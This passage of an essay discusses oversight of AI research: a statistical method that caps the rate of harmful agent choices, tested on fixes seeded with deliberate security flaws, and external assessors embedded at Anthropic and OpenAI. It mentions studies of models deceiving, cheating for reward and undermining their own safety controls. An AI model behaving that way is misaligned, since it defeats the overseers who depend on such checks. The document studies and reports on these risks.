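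Late results weaken the guarantee at first. If they can arrive up to *D* decisions late, the limit on the average rate of harm after *n* decisions rises by *D*/*n*. With a delay of 50 decisions, that adds 50 percentage points after 100 decisions and five points after 1,000. A board that approves a few large projects a year would never make enough decisions for the guarantee to be much use. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

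One of their experiments gives an idea of how much is lost by being cautious. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough fix had about an even chance of containing a deliberate security flaw, and the least thorough was always safe. Ten weaker models judged the fixes, each seeing only four other files from the project.

| Target rate of flawed fixes | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved |
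|---|---|---|
| 0% (always the least thorough fix) | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met the 5% target, but it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the most cautious policy from no oversight. Nearly half of the most thorough fixes were harmless, so overseers who could identify those would have kept much more of the benefit. Caution sacrificed less performance in a text-based adventure game, where the ethical choices were often also the ones that scored well. With a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as before.

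A reviewer who doesn't understand a plan may also be wrong to refuse it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue for limiting the power of any single judgement that nobody can verify when the decision is due. Writing about computer science conferences, they classify ethics and technical soundness as only partly checkable at that point, and a paper's importance as not checkable at all. They propose that the person who makes a criticism shouldn't also turn it into a vote to reject. Someone independent would first check that the criticism is clear and supported by evidence, and the submitting authors could challenge it.

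An ethics board could treat a reviewer's objections the same way, which would protect good plans from confused criticism. But a conference can tolerate the risk of accepting a paper when an objection turns out to be weak. When an objection to a dangerous experiment turns out to be weak, a board would need to ask more questions by default instead of automatically approving the plan.

### Assessors inside the companies

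In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside experts work inside their companies, which gives other outsiders a way to learn about research they can't inspect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish all its safety-relevant information because some would help malicious people or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

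The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Two of METR's reviews show how much the terms of an outside review can differ. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an older agreement and saw only Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. The company could have stopped publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact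 non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. In this second review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, reports that the agreements allow outside experts to consult internal models, source code and training data.

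Each group's assignment determines what it can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work.

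*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

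Goldman's test of interests and biases applies to the assessors too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of his complaint. METR has also disagreed in print about the warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement still gives it influence over assessors who want the arrangement to continue.

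Such assessors could give an ethics board the expertise it lacks, and they can see a project while there is still time to change it. But the board would need to know what they were allowed to examine. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. If assessors can't look where a problem might be, they won't find it even if it exists, so a lack of findings gives a board no reason to approve the plan.
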